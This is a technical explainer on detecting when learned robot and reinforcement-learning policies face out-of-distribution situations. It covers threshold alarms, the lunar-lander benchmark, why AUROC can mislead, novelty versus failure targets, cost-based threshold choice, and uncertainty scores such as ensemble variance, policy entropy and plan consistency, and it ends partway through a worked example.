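# Detecting when a learned policy is outside its training distribution: scores, fitted thresholds and gradual drift

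## How a threshold detector watches a trained policy

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. A computer can learn this rule from data, for example by trial and error guided by a numerical reward (reinforcement learning) or by copying recorded demonstrations (imitation learning). Robot arms, walking robots and game-playing programs can all run on learned policies. After training, developers often freeze the policy's parameters before deploying it.

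A frozen policy returns an action for any input. If a sensor breaks, the policy still outputs a motor command, and nothing in the command shows that it may be unreliable. Inputs that arise under the training conditions are in-distribution, and inputs that arise under different conditions are out-of-distribution (OOD). An OOD detector is a second program that runs beside the policy and raises an alarm when the situation no longer resembles training. It does not determine whether the unfamiliar situation is harmful.

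### The alarm rule

At each time step, the world is in some state, the policy receives an observation of that state and returns an action, and the action helps determine the next state. A state, an action and the state that follows make up a transition. An episode is a run of steps from a starting position to an end, such as a landing, a crash or a time limit. Its trajectory is the sequence of states and actions along the way.

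At each step t the detector computes a single number, the score s_t, which should be higher the less the situation looks like training. The developers choose a threshold h in advance. The rule is then:

> alarm at step t if s_t ≥ h

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) give the rule in this form in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, and take h from normal runs not used to fit the score. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses a nearly identical rule, in which the score covers a short window of recent observations and actions and must be strictly greater than the threshold.

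*Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) plots a score against its threshold over an episode of CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The score measures how much several separately trained networks disagree about the value of each action. It stayed below the threshold for almost the whole episode with the ordinary pole, but was above it from the first steps with a pole four times as long.

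Researchers often evaluate a score without a threshold, by how reliably it ranks shifted steps above normal ones, usually measured by AUROC. Such a measure does not show whether the scores in a shifted run ever reach the chosen threshold h, so a detector can rank steps very well and still raise no alarm during an entire fault.

An alarm's usefulness also depends on the response it triggers. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) suggest that a self-driving car respond by parking at the roadside. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026), a humanoid robot switches from its walking policy to a balancing policy when either its predicted-failure score or its uncertainty score crosses a fixed threshold.

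The simplest response to an alarm is to stop the robot. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, using a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action policy, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their monitor accumulates evidence that a learned safety condition no longer holds, and its alarm locks the arm's brakes. Across 180 runs with injected faults, this reduced the share in which the arm left its permitted workspace from 46 to 11 percent. The share in which it finished the task was already low and fell from 6.7 to 5.6 percent. Under some faults, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

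What a system does after an alarm also determines how many false alarms are acceptable. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated robot arms that stop, reset and restart the task after an alarm. Under the paper's cost model, even a detector that flagged every failure immediately would be worse than no detector if it interrupted more than about 2.0 to 3.3 percent of the episodes that would otherwise have succeeded.

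### The lunar-lander task

*Lunar Lander*, a page in the documentation for the reinforcement learning library Gymnasium, describes a small simulated task that illustrates these parts. A spacecraft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and has to land on a pad. Its state consists of eight numbers: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, tilt, speed of rotation, and two flags that show whether each leg touches the ground. The policy can fire the left, main or right engine, or do nothing.

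The reward rises as the craft gets closer to the pad, slows down and becomes more upright, and it falls slightly whenever an engine fires. The craft gets 100 points for coming to rest and loses 100 for crashing. An episode counts as solved if it scores at least 200 points in total. The user can change gravity or switch on wind to quickly create conditions that were not in the policy's training.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) turned the task into a benchmark for detectors. They trained one policy until it averaged about 230 points, froze it, and fitted eight detectors on 30 normal runs. They then introduced nine faults, with 20 runs for each. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, and the fault began a third of the way through, which left up to 334 steps for a detector to respond.

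### Why a policy differs from an image classifier

Much of the research on OOD detection concerns image classifiers. The label a classifier gives one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, so testers can shuffle the pictures without changing the results.

A policy's action at one step affects the state it receives at the next. Suppose the lander's left engine fires for a few steps too long. The craft tilts, the policy responds by firing a different engine, and that changes the velocity, which the policy then responds to as well. Soon most of the eight numbers in the state differ from what they would have been, even though the original fault was brief and affected only one engine.

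A policy learned from demonstrations can leave its training distribution without any fault, because each small error moves it towards states that the demonstrations cover less well. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some control tasks, any smooth, deterministic policy learned only from demonstrations has an error that exceeds its error on the demonstration data by a factor exponential in the episode length. This happens even though disturbances in these tasks die out quickly by themselves. In the paper's simulations, policies that commit to several actions at a time, or that sample actions from a more flexible distribution, drifted much less.

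This knock-on effect partly helps a detector, because a fault it can't observe directly may push the system into plainly unusual states. When Mittag and colleagues made the lander's engine stick, the detector that ranked best considered only how common a state was and ignored actions. It responded to the unusual positions and speeds that followed, and Mittag and colleagues caution against reading the result as a diagnosis of the engine. Such a detector responds late, because its score can't rise until the trajectory has changed.

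Successive steps are also strongly correlated. The lander's position at step 101 is almost the same as at step 100, so a hundred consecutive steps carry much less information than a hundred unrelated photographs, and false alarms tend to cluster. Mittag and colleagues' study of transition irreversibility therefore treated each independently trained policy as one observation in its statistics, rather than each step or episode. They also found that scores drift during an episode even when nothing is wrong, so they compared a shifted run with a clean run at the same time step.

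### Kinds of shift

Nasvytis and colleagues distinguish sensory shifts, which change what the policy observes, from semantic shifts, which change how the world behaves. Tests of policies often use four more specific kinds of shift, and the lander can encounter all of them.

When observations are corrupted, the craft flies as before but the readings are wrong. For example, the eight numbers may contain random noise, or a reading may occasionally drop to zero. Changed dynamics make the same action have a different result, though the readings are still correct. Stronger gravity would do this. The lander benchmark instead multiplies every change in the state by a constant factor, as a different mass or engine power might.

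An actuator fault breaks the link between the action the policy commands and the action the machine carries out. A stuck engine repeats an old action whatever the new command is. Ordinary logs may record only the command, and then the fault shows up only in the motion. When observations are delayed, the policy's input is a true reading from a few steps ago, up to ten in the lander benchmark. Each delayed reading looks ordinary by itself but doesn't match the recent actions.

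The benchmark simplifies the noise, missing readings and delays. Mittag and colleagues added them to recordings of finished flights, so the policy never reacted to them. A real noisy sensor would alter the flight as well as the recording. The engine faults and changed dynamics did affect the flights as they happened.

Shifts also differ in pace and size. An abrupt shift reaches full strength in one step, as when an engine jams. A gradual drift grows in small steps. In the lander benchmark, the change in dynamics builds up over 200 steps to imitate mechanical wear, and at first the flight is nearly indistinguishable from a normal one. A subtle shift stays small or leaves each single observation looking normal. Delay is one example, and another may be the smudge on a robot's camera lens that Nasvytis and colleagues describe, which adds the same systematic error to every reading. The categories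 overlap, since a drift may level off while it is still subtle.

### The measures, worked out on ten scores

Suppose the lander's main engine starts to weaken at step 6 of a ten-step run. The detector's scores, invented for the purpose, are these:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | normal | normal | normal | normal | normal | shifted | shifted | shifted | shifted | shifted |
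| Score | 12 | 31 | 18 | 44 | 15 | 27 | 38 | 52 | 71 | 90 |

Let the threshold h be 40.

The false-alarm rate per step is the share of normal steps that raise an alarm. Only step 4 does, so the rate is 1 in 5, or 20 percent. The false-alarm rate per episode is the share of normal episodes with at least one alarm, and it can be far higher. If the run had ended safely after step 5, it would have counted as a normal episode with an alarm, making the rate for that one episode 100 percent. Mittag and colleagues set most of their thresholds so that about 5 percent of normal steps raised an alarm. At that rate, a normal run of 500 steps would average 25 alarms, far too many if each one forced a reset.

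The detection rate per step is the share of shifted steps that raise an alarm. Here, steps 8, 9 and 10 raise one, so the rate is 3 out of 5, or 60 percent. The detection rate per episode is the share of shifted episodes with at least one alarm after the shift begins, so this episode counts as detected.

Detection delay is the number of steps from the start of the shift to the next alarm. The shift starts at step 6 and the alarm comes at step 8, so the delay is 2 steps.

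AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", can be calculated without drawing the curve or using the threshold of 40. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen shifted step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Five shifted and five normal steps make 25 pairs. The shifted score of 27 is higher than three normal scores (12, 18 and 15), 38 is higher than four, and 52, 71 and 90 are each higher than all five. The shifted step therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.88. A useless score would get about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

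FPR at 95% TPR is the false-alarm rate per step (the false-positive rate, FPR) when the threshold is just low enough to give a detection rate (the true-positive rate, TPR) of 95 percent on shifted steps. With only five shifted steps, 95 percent means all of them, so the threshold has to come down to 27. Two of the five normal scores, 31 and 44, are at least that high, so the false-alarm rate is 40 percent. The calculation needs the scores of the shifted steps, which nobody has before the fault occurs. Published values can also measure different things under the same name, because some papers count the shifted data as the positives and others the normal data, as Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) point out in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*.

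Moving the threshold changes everything in this example except the ranking:

| Threshold h | False-alarm rate per step | Detection rate per step | Detection delay | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 40% | 100% | 0 steps | 0.88 |
| 40 | 20% | 60% | 2 steps | 0.88 |
| 60 | 0% | 40% | 3 steps | 0.88 |
| 95 | 0% | 0% | no alarm | 0.88 |

### Good rankings, silent alarms

The bottom row has real counterparts. One detector in the lander benchmark, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), uses a group of neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and takes the smallest prediction error as its score. Its threshold was the highest score in a held-out set of normal data. Against gradual drift, PEDM had the best AUROC of the eight detectors, 0.869, but Mittag and colleagues report an average delay of 326 steps out of a possible 334, counting runs with no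 alarm as 334. Against an abrupt change in the dynamics, its AUROC was 0.927 and its average delay was 297 steps. When the dynamics changed only while the main engine fired, PEDM again had the best AUROC, though it was only 0.636, and the average delay was the full 334 steps because PEDM raised no alarm in any of the 20 runs.

The same problem had appeared earlier in image classification. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that a perfect AUROC shows only that some threshold separates the two groups, while a working system needs one threshold, chosen before the unfamiliar data arrive. They set the threshold of an existing image detector, ODIN, to give a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and tested it on three unfamiliar sets of pictures. It missed 4 percent of the first set, 11 percent of the second and 51 percent of the third, where the AUROC was still 0.90. More recently, *Dataset Identity,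 Not Novelty* (2026) compared inflated test results for image detectors, measured by AUROC and at a working threshold, and found that the inflation in AUROC poorly predicted the inflation at the threshold.

Choosing a detector by AUROC alone can lead to the wrong choice. Under gradual drift on the lander, a detector based on simple statistics of the last few observations had a lower AUROC (0.799) than PEDM. But with its own threshold, it raised its first alarm after 81 steps on average, about 245 steps sooner than PEDM.

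## Deciding what the alarm should mean

An alarm can mean that the situation is new, that the environment's dynamics have changed, or that the policy is about to fail. These overlap, because policies tend to fail more often in new situations. But each can occur without the others, so developers have to choose which one the detector should detect.

Novel inputs can be harmless. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) repeats the example of a ground robot that learns from camera images of buildings with white ceilings to avoid collisions. In a building with black ceilings, the images are new and a neural network's uncertainty is often high, even though the ceiling's colour has nothing to do with where the walls are.

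Novelty and failure don't always occur together. In *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024), a simulated robot arm trained to move a box to a goal failed once in 100 runs in its training environment. With a box twenty times heavier, it still succeeded in 82 of 100 runs.

### What counts as unknown

Haider and colleagues give three reasons a situation may be unknown to a policy. The environment may have changed since training, the policy may have explored only part of it, or the policy may have learned too little from what it did encounter. Their experiments cover only changes in the environment.

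Their strictest definition counts every state, transition or episode that did not occur in training as unknown. This makes it possible to give firm guarantees about the policy's behaviour, since it has all been observed before, but it leaves no room for generalisation. The alternative is to accept situations similar enough to training, and Haider and colleagues list seven kinds of similarity:

| Similarity in | How to measure it | Difficulty |
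|---|---|---|
| Single states | Distance between two state vectors | Ignores time and dynamics |
| Trajectories | Distances summed over the steps | A nearby path of a different shape counts as more similar than a distant path of the same shape |
| The process | Probability under a model of training, or error in predicting the next state | The true process is usually too complex to model exactly |
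| Context | Physical parameters such as friction | Does not capture meaning |
| Meaning | For example, which objects an image contains | No general measure exists |
| Reward | Expected future reward | The reward is usually unavailable after deployment |
| The task | Whether the goal is the same | Throwing boxes instead of lifting them produces different states in an unchanged environment |

### Five disturbances and three detectors

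The arm had to pick up a box from a table and carry it to a goal. Haider and colleagues trained the policy for 3 million steps, froze it, and recorded 100 normal episodes for fitting the detectors. They then ran 100 episodes under each of five disturbances. The table below shows how many episodes in each condition meet four possible definitions of an event that should raise an alarm. The design of the conditions determines the first two columns, and the last two come from the results. A drop means the box fell to the table or floor from a height of more than 10 cm.

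| Condition (100 episodes each) | New situation | Changed dynamics | Task failed | Box dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Box near the table's edge | 100 | 0 | 11 | 12 |
| Box 20 times heavier | 100 | 100 | 18 | 30 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 100 | 100 | 44 | 36 |
| Box sliding at a steady speed | 100 | 100 | 56 | 68 |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 100 | 100 | 86 | 52 |

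They compared three detectors, each based on a different kind of similarity. A nearest-state detector measures the distance from the current state to the states in the normal episodes. A sequence detector uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier steps, to predict several future states. The third detector, PEDM, is the ensemble dynamics model from the lunar-lander benchmark and predicts only the next state.

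Haider and colleagues first scored the detectors on novelty, counting every step in a disturbed environment as shifted. They then scored the detectors on preventing drops, with each threshold set so that 99 percent of steps in separate normal runs scored below it. To find the last step at which an alarm could still have helped, they replayed every episode with a drop, switching off the arm's movements earlier and earlier until the drop no longer happened. That step came on average 10 to 20 steps before the drop, depending on the disturbance. Only an alarm before that step counted as a detection.

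| Disturbance | AUROC: nearest state | AUROC: sequence | AUROC: PEDM | In time: nearest state | In time: sequence | In time: PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large box | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 83% | 94% | 98% |
| Heavy box | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 10% | 13% | 43% |
| Sphere | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 58% | 69% | 81% |
| Box near edge | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 92% | 67% | 75% |
| Sliding box | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 18% | 32% | 29% |
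| Average | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 52% | 55% | 65% |

The three detectors are practically tied on detecting novelty, but PEDM leads on preventing drops, by 10 percentage points on average and by 30 with the heavy box. The observations contain only positions and movements, so a box's weight doesn't show until the gripper touches it, and then only in how the box moves. The nearest-state detector is the best by either measure when the box is near the edge, because the state is extreme from the start.

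None of the three is a good failure alarm. If an alarm counts as false when no preventable drop follows it, their false-alarm rates per episode average 81 to 85 percent. Most of these alarms are correct as novelty alarms, because the environment had changed.

Haider and colleagues recommend a fixed order of work:

1. Define the operating domain, meaning the conditions under which the system is supposed to work.
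2. Work out how unknown situations could show up in this task.
3. Choose a detector that suits those situations.
4. Set the threshold.
5. Choose a fallback that takes over after an alarm.

The operating domain and the training data may differ from the start. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) defined an operating domain for a program that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images in the public training set fell inside it. The fallback matters as much as the detector. Switching off the arm could have prevented all 30 drops of the heavy box, but only 27 of the 68 drops of the sliding box.

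### Changes the policy never encounters

A dynamics alarm can miss a fault because the policy's actions determine what data the detector gets, a problem described in *GalilAI* (Sontakke, Iota and colleagues, 2021). Suppose the lunar lander's right engine is dead, but the policy never fires it during a descent. The trajectory is then the same as with a working engine, so no score computed from it can reveal the fault.

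Even when the fault does affect the data, the data may have several explanations. Sontakke and colleagues imagine a policy that has learned to land an aircraft in various crosswinds. When the aircraft loses an engine, the policy treats the strange readings as the effect of strong wind and increases the fuel flow, which could be disastrous. An experienced pilot might instead swing the nose from side to side to test how well the aircraft responds.

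GalilAI automates this kind of experiment. It counts a situation as new only if something that stayed constant throughout training has changed. For a robot that trained on cubes of many weights, a heavy cube is familiar and a broken motor is new, although both can make the robot fail to lift the cube. The method first collects the training environments that most resemble the present one (in this example, those with heavy cubes). It then searches for a sequence of actions whose results separate these environments and the present one into two clearly distinct groups. If the present environment ends up in a group by itself, the method classifies it as new.

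In tests on a simulated three-fingered robot, GalilAI raised no false alarms. It always detected a changed sensor frame rate, but reliably detected changes in motor damping or block mass only when they were large. On two simulated running robots, it often missed a 20 percent change in body mass. The method also has to try many actions, including headstands and front flips in the simulated tests. A real machine with an unknown fault may not have time for this, or may break while doing it.

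### The case for detecting novelty

A novelty alarm needs no examples of failure. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) explains that such examples are hard to get because causing failures on purpose can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and because there are too many ways to fail to collect and label them all. Normal runs are much easier to record. A detector fitted only on normal runs can also respond to an unforeseen fault, as long as the fault affects what the detector measures.

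In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) asked how much a perfect novelty detector would help an image classifier. They simulated one using the true labels of 27 unfamiliar sets of pictures, and tested two classifiers on each set. When the unfamiliar pictures showed objects of unknown classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7 percent of the classifier's errors in most cases, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar pictures. With altered pictures, such as blurred or brightened ones, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

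The boundary between familiar and novel inputs is also arbitrary. In one example, brightening the pictures by a factor of 2 lowered accuracy from 94 to 80 percent, and a factor of 4 lowered it to 38 percent. The training data doesn't determine which of these pictures are "out of distribution".

### The case for detecting failure

An alarm for failure causes fewer needless stops than an alarm for novelty. Römer and colleagues studied imitation-learned policies on five robot tasks, including episodes in which the policy succeeded despite a disturbance. One existing novelty detector, which measures how far an observation lies from clusters of normal ones, raised an alarm in 76 percent of successful episodes.

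FIPER combines a score for how novel an observation is with a score for the policy's uncertainty over possible actions. With one type of threshold, raising an alarm when either score passed its threshold caught every failure but interrupted 95 percent of successful episodes. Requiring both scores to pass caught 91 percent of failures and interrupted 35 percent of successes. FIPER and *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) both fit their scores and thresholds on successful runs alone. A failure alarm can therefore be fitted without failures, though testing it still requires them. The later section on fitted thresholds covers classifiers trained on failures.

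But failure signals can miss errors when the input is very unusual. Dario and colleagues compared two monitors for a runway detector. The novelty monitor uses simple image properties such as brightness, while the model-error monitor checks whether the detector's internal values resemble those from its correct detections. Under the strongest random noise, the detector was wrong on 82 percent of images, and the model-error monitor caught only about 6 percent of these errors. The novelty monitor caught them all, but only because it rejected every image, including the 18 percent the detector got right.

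"Failure" also needs a definition. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) separates erratic behaviour, which should trigger an alarm as quickly as possible, from smooth movement that makes no progress on the task, which takes longer to detect. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) raises an alarm when measured costs exceed a bound guaranteed for training conditions. This method ignores changes that do no harm, but the robot has to incur some of the costs before the alarm.

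### The choice fixes the labels

Testing a detector, or fitting a threshold with a classifier, requires labelled examples, and the labels depend on what the alarm should detect. Haider and colleagues' 600 episodes contain 500 positives if the target is novelty, 400 if it is changed dynamics, 216 if it is task failure and 198 if it is a dropped box. The labels for novelty and task failure differ on 286 episodes, nearly half. These are the 285 disturbed episodes in which the arm succeeded and the one normal episode in which it failed. A classifier trained on the novelty labels would learn to stop the arm in those 285 successful episodes.

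The target also determines which data count as normal. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of threshold selection for image classifiers, labels each example by whether the classifier got it right, so even the training data contain examples the monitor should reject. Guérin and colleagues removed misclassified examples from the training data before fitting one type of monitor. The monitor's average detection rate for errors rose from 75 to 77 percent, without a noticeable loss of precision.

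A tester can check a classifier's answer for each picture, but a policy usually has no single correct action at each step, so someone has to decide at which step a failed episode becomes a failure. One choice is Haider and colleagues' last preventable step, but that step depends on which fallback takes over.

### What a miss and a needless stop cost

Once the target is clear, the threshold depends on two costs and a probability. Let M be the cost of missing a shift, S the cost of a needless stop, and π the probability of a shift. D(h) and F(h) are the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at threshold h. All of these must refer to the same unit, either steps or episodes. If a correct alarm costs nothing and always prevents the harm, the expected cost is

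> L(h) = π · M · (1 − D(h)) + (1 − π) · S · F(h)

The best threshold is the one with the lowest L(h). The same rule also works for a single score s. Let q(s) be the probability that the situation is shifted, given that score. Ignoring the score costs q(s) · M on average, and stopping costs (1 − q(s)) · S. Stopping is therefore the cheaper choice when

> q(s) ≥ S / (S + M)

If a miss costs 99 times as much as a needless stop, the detector should raise an alarm as soon as the probability of a shift reaches 1 percent. To find the corresponding score, let f₁(s) and f₀(s) be how common the score is among shifted and normal cases. By Bayes' rule, and provided that higher scores always make a shift more likely, the cut-off is the score at which

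> f₁(s) / f₀(s) = (1 − π) · S / (π · M)

The rarer the shift, the stronger the evidence has to be. The ten-score example from the previous section shows the effect of the costs. Suppose that 1 percent of steps are shifted and that a needless stop costs 1 unit:

| Threshold h | Expected cost per step if a miss costs 100 | Expected cost per step if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
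| 40 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 60 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 95 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The best of the four thresholds is 27 in one case and 60 in the other, although the detector and its scores are the same.

Which target is worth monitoring can also depend on how harmful a missed error is compared with a needless rejection. On Dario and colleagues' ordinary test images, the runway detector was wrong 20.2 percent of the time. The model-error monitor caught errors on 4.0 percent of all images and needlessly rejected 6.6 percent, so by the formula it is worth using if a missed error is more than about 1.7 times as harmful as a needless rejection. The novelty monitor caught errors on 4.1 percent of images but needlessly rejected 15.0 percent, so the ratio must exceed about 3.7 for it to be worth using. Using both monitors, together with a check that the aircraft was inside its operating domain, caught nearly half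 of the errors and needlessly rejected 31.1 percent of all images. This combination is better than the model-error monitor alone only if a missed error is more than about 4.3 times as harmful as a needless rejection.

M is hard to determine for a novelty alarm because it depends on how often the new situation leads to harm and whether the fallback can prevent it. In Haider and colleagues' tests, a timely stop could have prevented 51 drops per 100 episodes with the large box but only 11 with the box near the edge. Missing the large box therefore does almost five times as much preventable harm, yet both cases get the same novelty label. The probability π is also hard to estimate for unforeseen shifts.

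Hodge and colleagues reviewed current practice and found that some researchers judge safety by a detector's recall or accuracy, as if "out of distribution" meant "unsafe". They advise developers to write a measurable requirement before building the detector, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. For safety-critical systems, they consider missing few cases more important than achieving a high AUROC, but they warn that too many false alarms slow the system down and make its operators distrust it.

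## Scores taken from the policy's own uncertainty and consistency

Once developers have decided what the alarm should mean, they can look for a suitable score in the policy's own outputs. Besides an action, many policies produce a probability for each action, an estimate of future reward, or a plan for the next few movements. Training makes these outputs precise and consistent in the situations it covers, but doesn't ensure that they stay so elsewhere. Scatter or contradiction among them can therefore serve as a score.

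### Disagreement between value estimates

Some reinforcement-learning policies choose actions by their value. The value Q(s, a) estimates the total reward that will follow if the policy takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual, with later rewards counting for less. The policy takes the action with the highest value. If developers train K value estimates instead of one, their variance can be the score:

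> U(s, a) = (1/K) · Σ (Q_k(s, a) − Q̄(s, a))²

Here Q̄ is the average of the K estimates. Estimates of 20, 21 and 22 have a variance of 0.67, while 5, 21 and 37 have a variance of 171. Both sets average 21, so the average alone would not show the difference.

The variance should reflect epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, because randomness in the world itself doesn't mark a situation as unfamiliar. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) explains the difference with cars on a highway. If nobody records the cars' speeds, the distances they cover in a given time will look random however much data there is. If the records include speed but every car drove equally fast, the uncertainty about other speeds is epistemic, and data on cars driving at those speeds would remove it.

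UBOOD needs a value-based policy whose network can give several estimates of the same value. The UBOOD paper compares two main ways of getting them. The bootstrap version has ten output heads on top of shared layers. The heads start from different random weights, and in some variants each head learns from a random 70 percent of the data. Another variant adds the output of a random network that stays fixed during training. The dropout version has only one output, but repeats the calculation 40 or 80 times with random units switched off. It uses "concrete" dropout, which learns how often to switch units off.

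Sedlmeier and colleagues tested both on a small grid with two rooms and on a lunar lander with a movable landing pad. On the grid, they trained the agent to walk from the left room to a goal in the right one, then tested it with the start on the right and the goal on the left. They trained the lander with the pad at the upper left and tested it with the pad moved towards the lower right. They measured detection by F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate per step and the share of alarms that are correct.

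On the grid, the bootstrap versions had F1 scores from 0.674 for the smallest change to 0.958 for a large one, and on the lander they reached 0.903. Dropout scored between 0.020 and 0.738 on the grid and between 0.280 and 0.484 on the lander, with no clear relation to the size of the change. A detector that flags every step gets an F1 of 0.67 if half the steps are shifted, so the bootstrap's 0.674 may show little ability to detect the smallest change. The lander test was fairly easy, because the policy's input included the pad's coordinates, which made the shift directly visible.

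With bootstrap heads, the gap in uncertainty between the original grid and the most altered one grew steadily during training. With dropout it did not, and at one point uncertainty fell sharply as the grid changed further, even though the policy's reward also fell. Sedlmeier and colleagues point to an explanation first offered for image classifiers, that the networks dropout produces have less capacity and vary less among themselves than separately trained ones. Variants of one network tend to make the same mistakes, which don't add to the variance between their predictions.

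### Policy entropy

Policies that output a probability for each action allow a simpler score, the entropy of those probabilities:

> H(π(s)) = − Σ π(a | s) · log π(a | s)

The sum runs over all actions a. Suppose the lunar lander's policy gives the main engine a probability of 97 percent and each of the other three actions 1 percent. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.17. If the policy gives each of the four actions 25 percent, the entropy is 1.39, the highest possible value.

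Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) proposed this score in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, under the name PEOC. It needs no extra model, and only its threshold has to be fitted. The reasoning is that good behaviour is mostly not random, so training should lower the entropy in the states it covers and leave it higher in others.

The test of PEOC, which uses a policy's entropy to detect unfamiliar situations, took place in CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. Of 40 policies trained on four levels each, the test used the eight that reached the maximum score. Entropy fell during training, as expected. But the finished policies' entropy distinguished new levels from the four training levels with a median AUROC of only 0.63, and for one policy the AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. Three general-purpose novelty detectors, fitted to the game images,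 had median AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.69.

The best score came from a copy of each policy saved after the first training update, with a median of 0.74. That copy has barely begun to learn the game, so its entropy can hardly measure how sure the finished policy is. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network first learns general features of the images, which help to recognise new levels, and later concentrates on features that matter for playing well.

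Entropy may have given weak results for finished policies because training lowers it on familiar states but doesn't keep it high on unfamiliar ones. A policy that has learned to run right in nearly every situation may do so with near certainty in a new level, even when this takes it into a chasm. Entropy would then be low just when an alarm is needed. It can also be high in a familiar state, for example when two actions are equally good. A policy that always outputs a single action without probabilities has no entropy to measure.

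### Checking the value estimate against a learned model

Some agents learn a model of their environment as well as a value function. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, use the two to check each other. The value function gives one estimate of a state's value, v(s). The agent can get a second estimate by letting the model predict one step ahead, taking the predicted reward and adding the value of the predicted next state. Predicting k steps ahead gives

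> v_k(s) = r₁ + γ·r₂ + … + γ^(k−1)·r_k + γ^k · v(s_k)

where r₁ to r_k are the predicted rewards, s_k is the predicted state after k steps, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The score is the standard deviation of v(s), v_1(s), v_2(s) and so on up to some v_n(s).

If the model and the value function were both right, all these estimates would be equal. For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the value function gives a familiar state a value of 10. If the model predicts a reward of 1 and a next state also worth 10, the one-step estimate is 1 + 0.9 · 10 = 10, and the score is 0. In an unfamiliar state, the value function might still give 10 while the model predicts a reward of 1 and a next state worth 4. The one-step estimate is then 4.6, and the score is 2.7.

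Unlike UBOOD, this method needs no additional networks, since many model-based agents already have both a model and a value function. The estimates differ on unfamiliar states because each one combines the two differently. The estimate with k = 0 uses only the value function, and estimates with larger k rely more on the model.

Filos and colleagues trained agents on five computer-generated games, then tested them on both training levels and new ones. The average score was low on the training levels and higher on the new ones. Training on more levels lowered the average score on new levels and improved the agents' play there. These averages don't show how often the score would correctly detect a new level.

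The two parts can agree and both be wrong. For example, a model that predicts no reward anywhere would agree perfectly with a value function that is zero everywhere. Filos and colleagues avoid this by training both on real experience. The risk is greater in agents such as Dreamer, which learns its value function only from the model's predictions, so the value function learns to agree with the model even where the model is wrong.

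### Comparing successive plans

Many imitation-learned robot policies have no value function. They plan a sequence of actions, carry out the first few, then plan again. A diffusion policy, for instance, produces each plan by starting from random noise and removing it in stages, so the same camera image can lead to different plans.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces a score called STAC (statistical temporal action consistency), which measures how far successive plans differ on the steps they share and adds up these differences over the episode. If a policy plans h actions at step t and carries out k of them, its next plan covers steps t + k to t + h − 1 again. With h = 16 and k = 8, the plans made at steps 0 and 8 both cover steps 8 to 15.

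STAC draws many plans each time and compares the distribution of old plans with that of new ones, because two single plans can differ when nothing is wrong. For example, a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side may first plan to go left and then plan to go right. Agia and colleagues tried several measures of distance between the distributions, including the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

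A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose the only thing that matters is the side on which the robot passes the obstacle. Let p be the share of old plans that go left and q the share of new plans that do. The KL divergence of the new plans from the old ones is

> D = q · ln(q / p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

With invented numbers, five comparisons might go like this:

| Comparison | Old plans going left | New plans going left | Distance D | Running total |
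|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: still open | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 2: chooses left | 50% | 90% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 3: keeps left | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.37 |
| 4: switches to right | 90% | 10% | 1.76 | 2.13 |
| 5: switches back | 10% | 90% | 1.76 | 3.88 |

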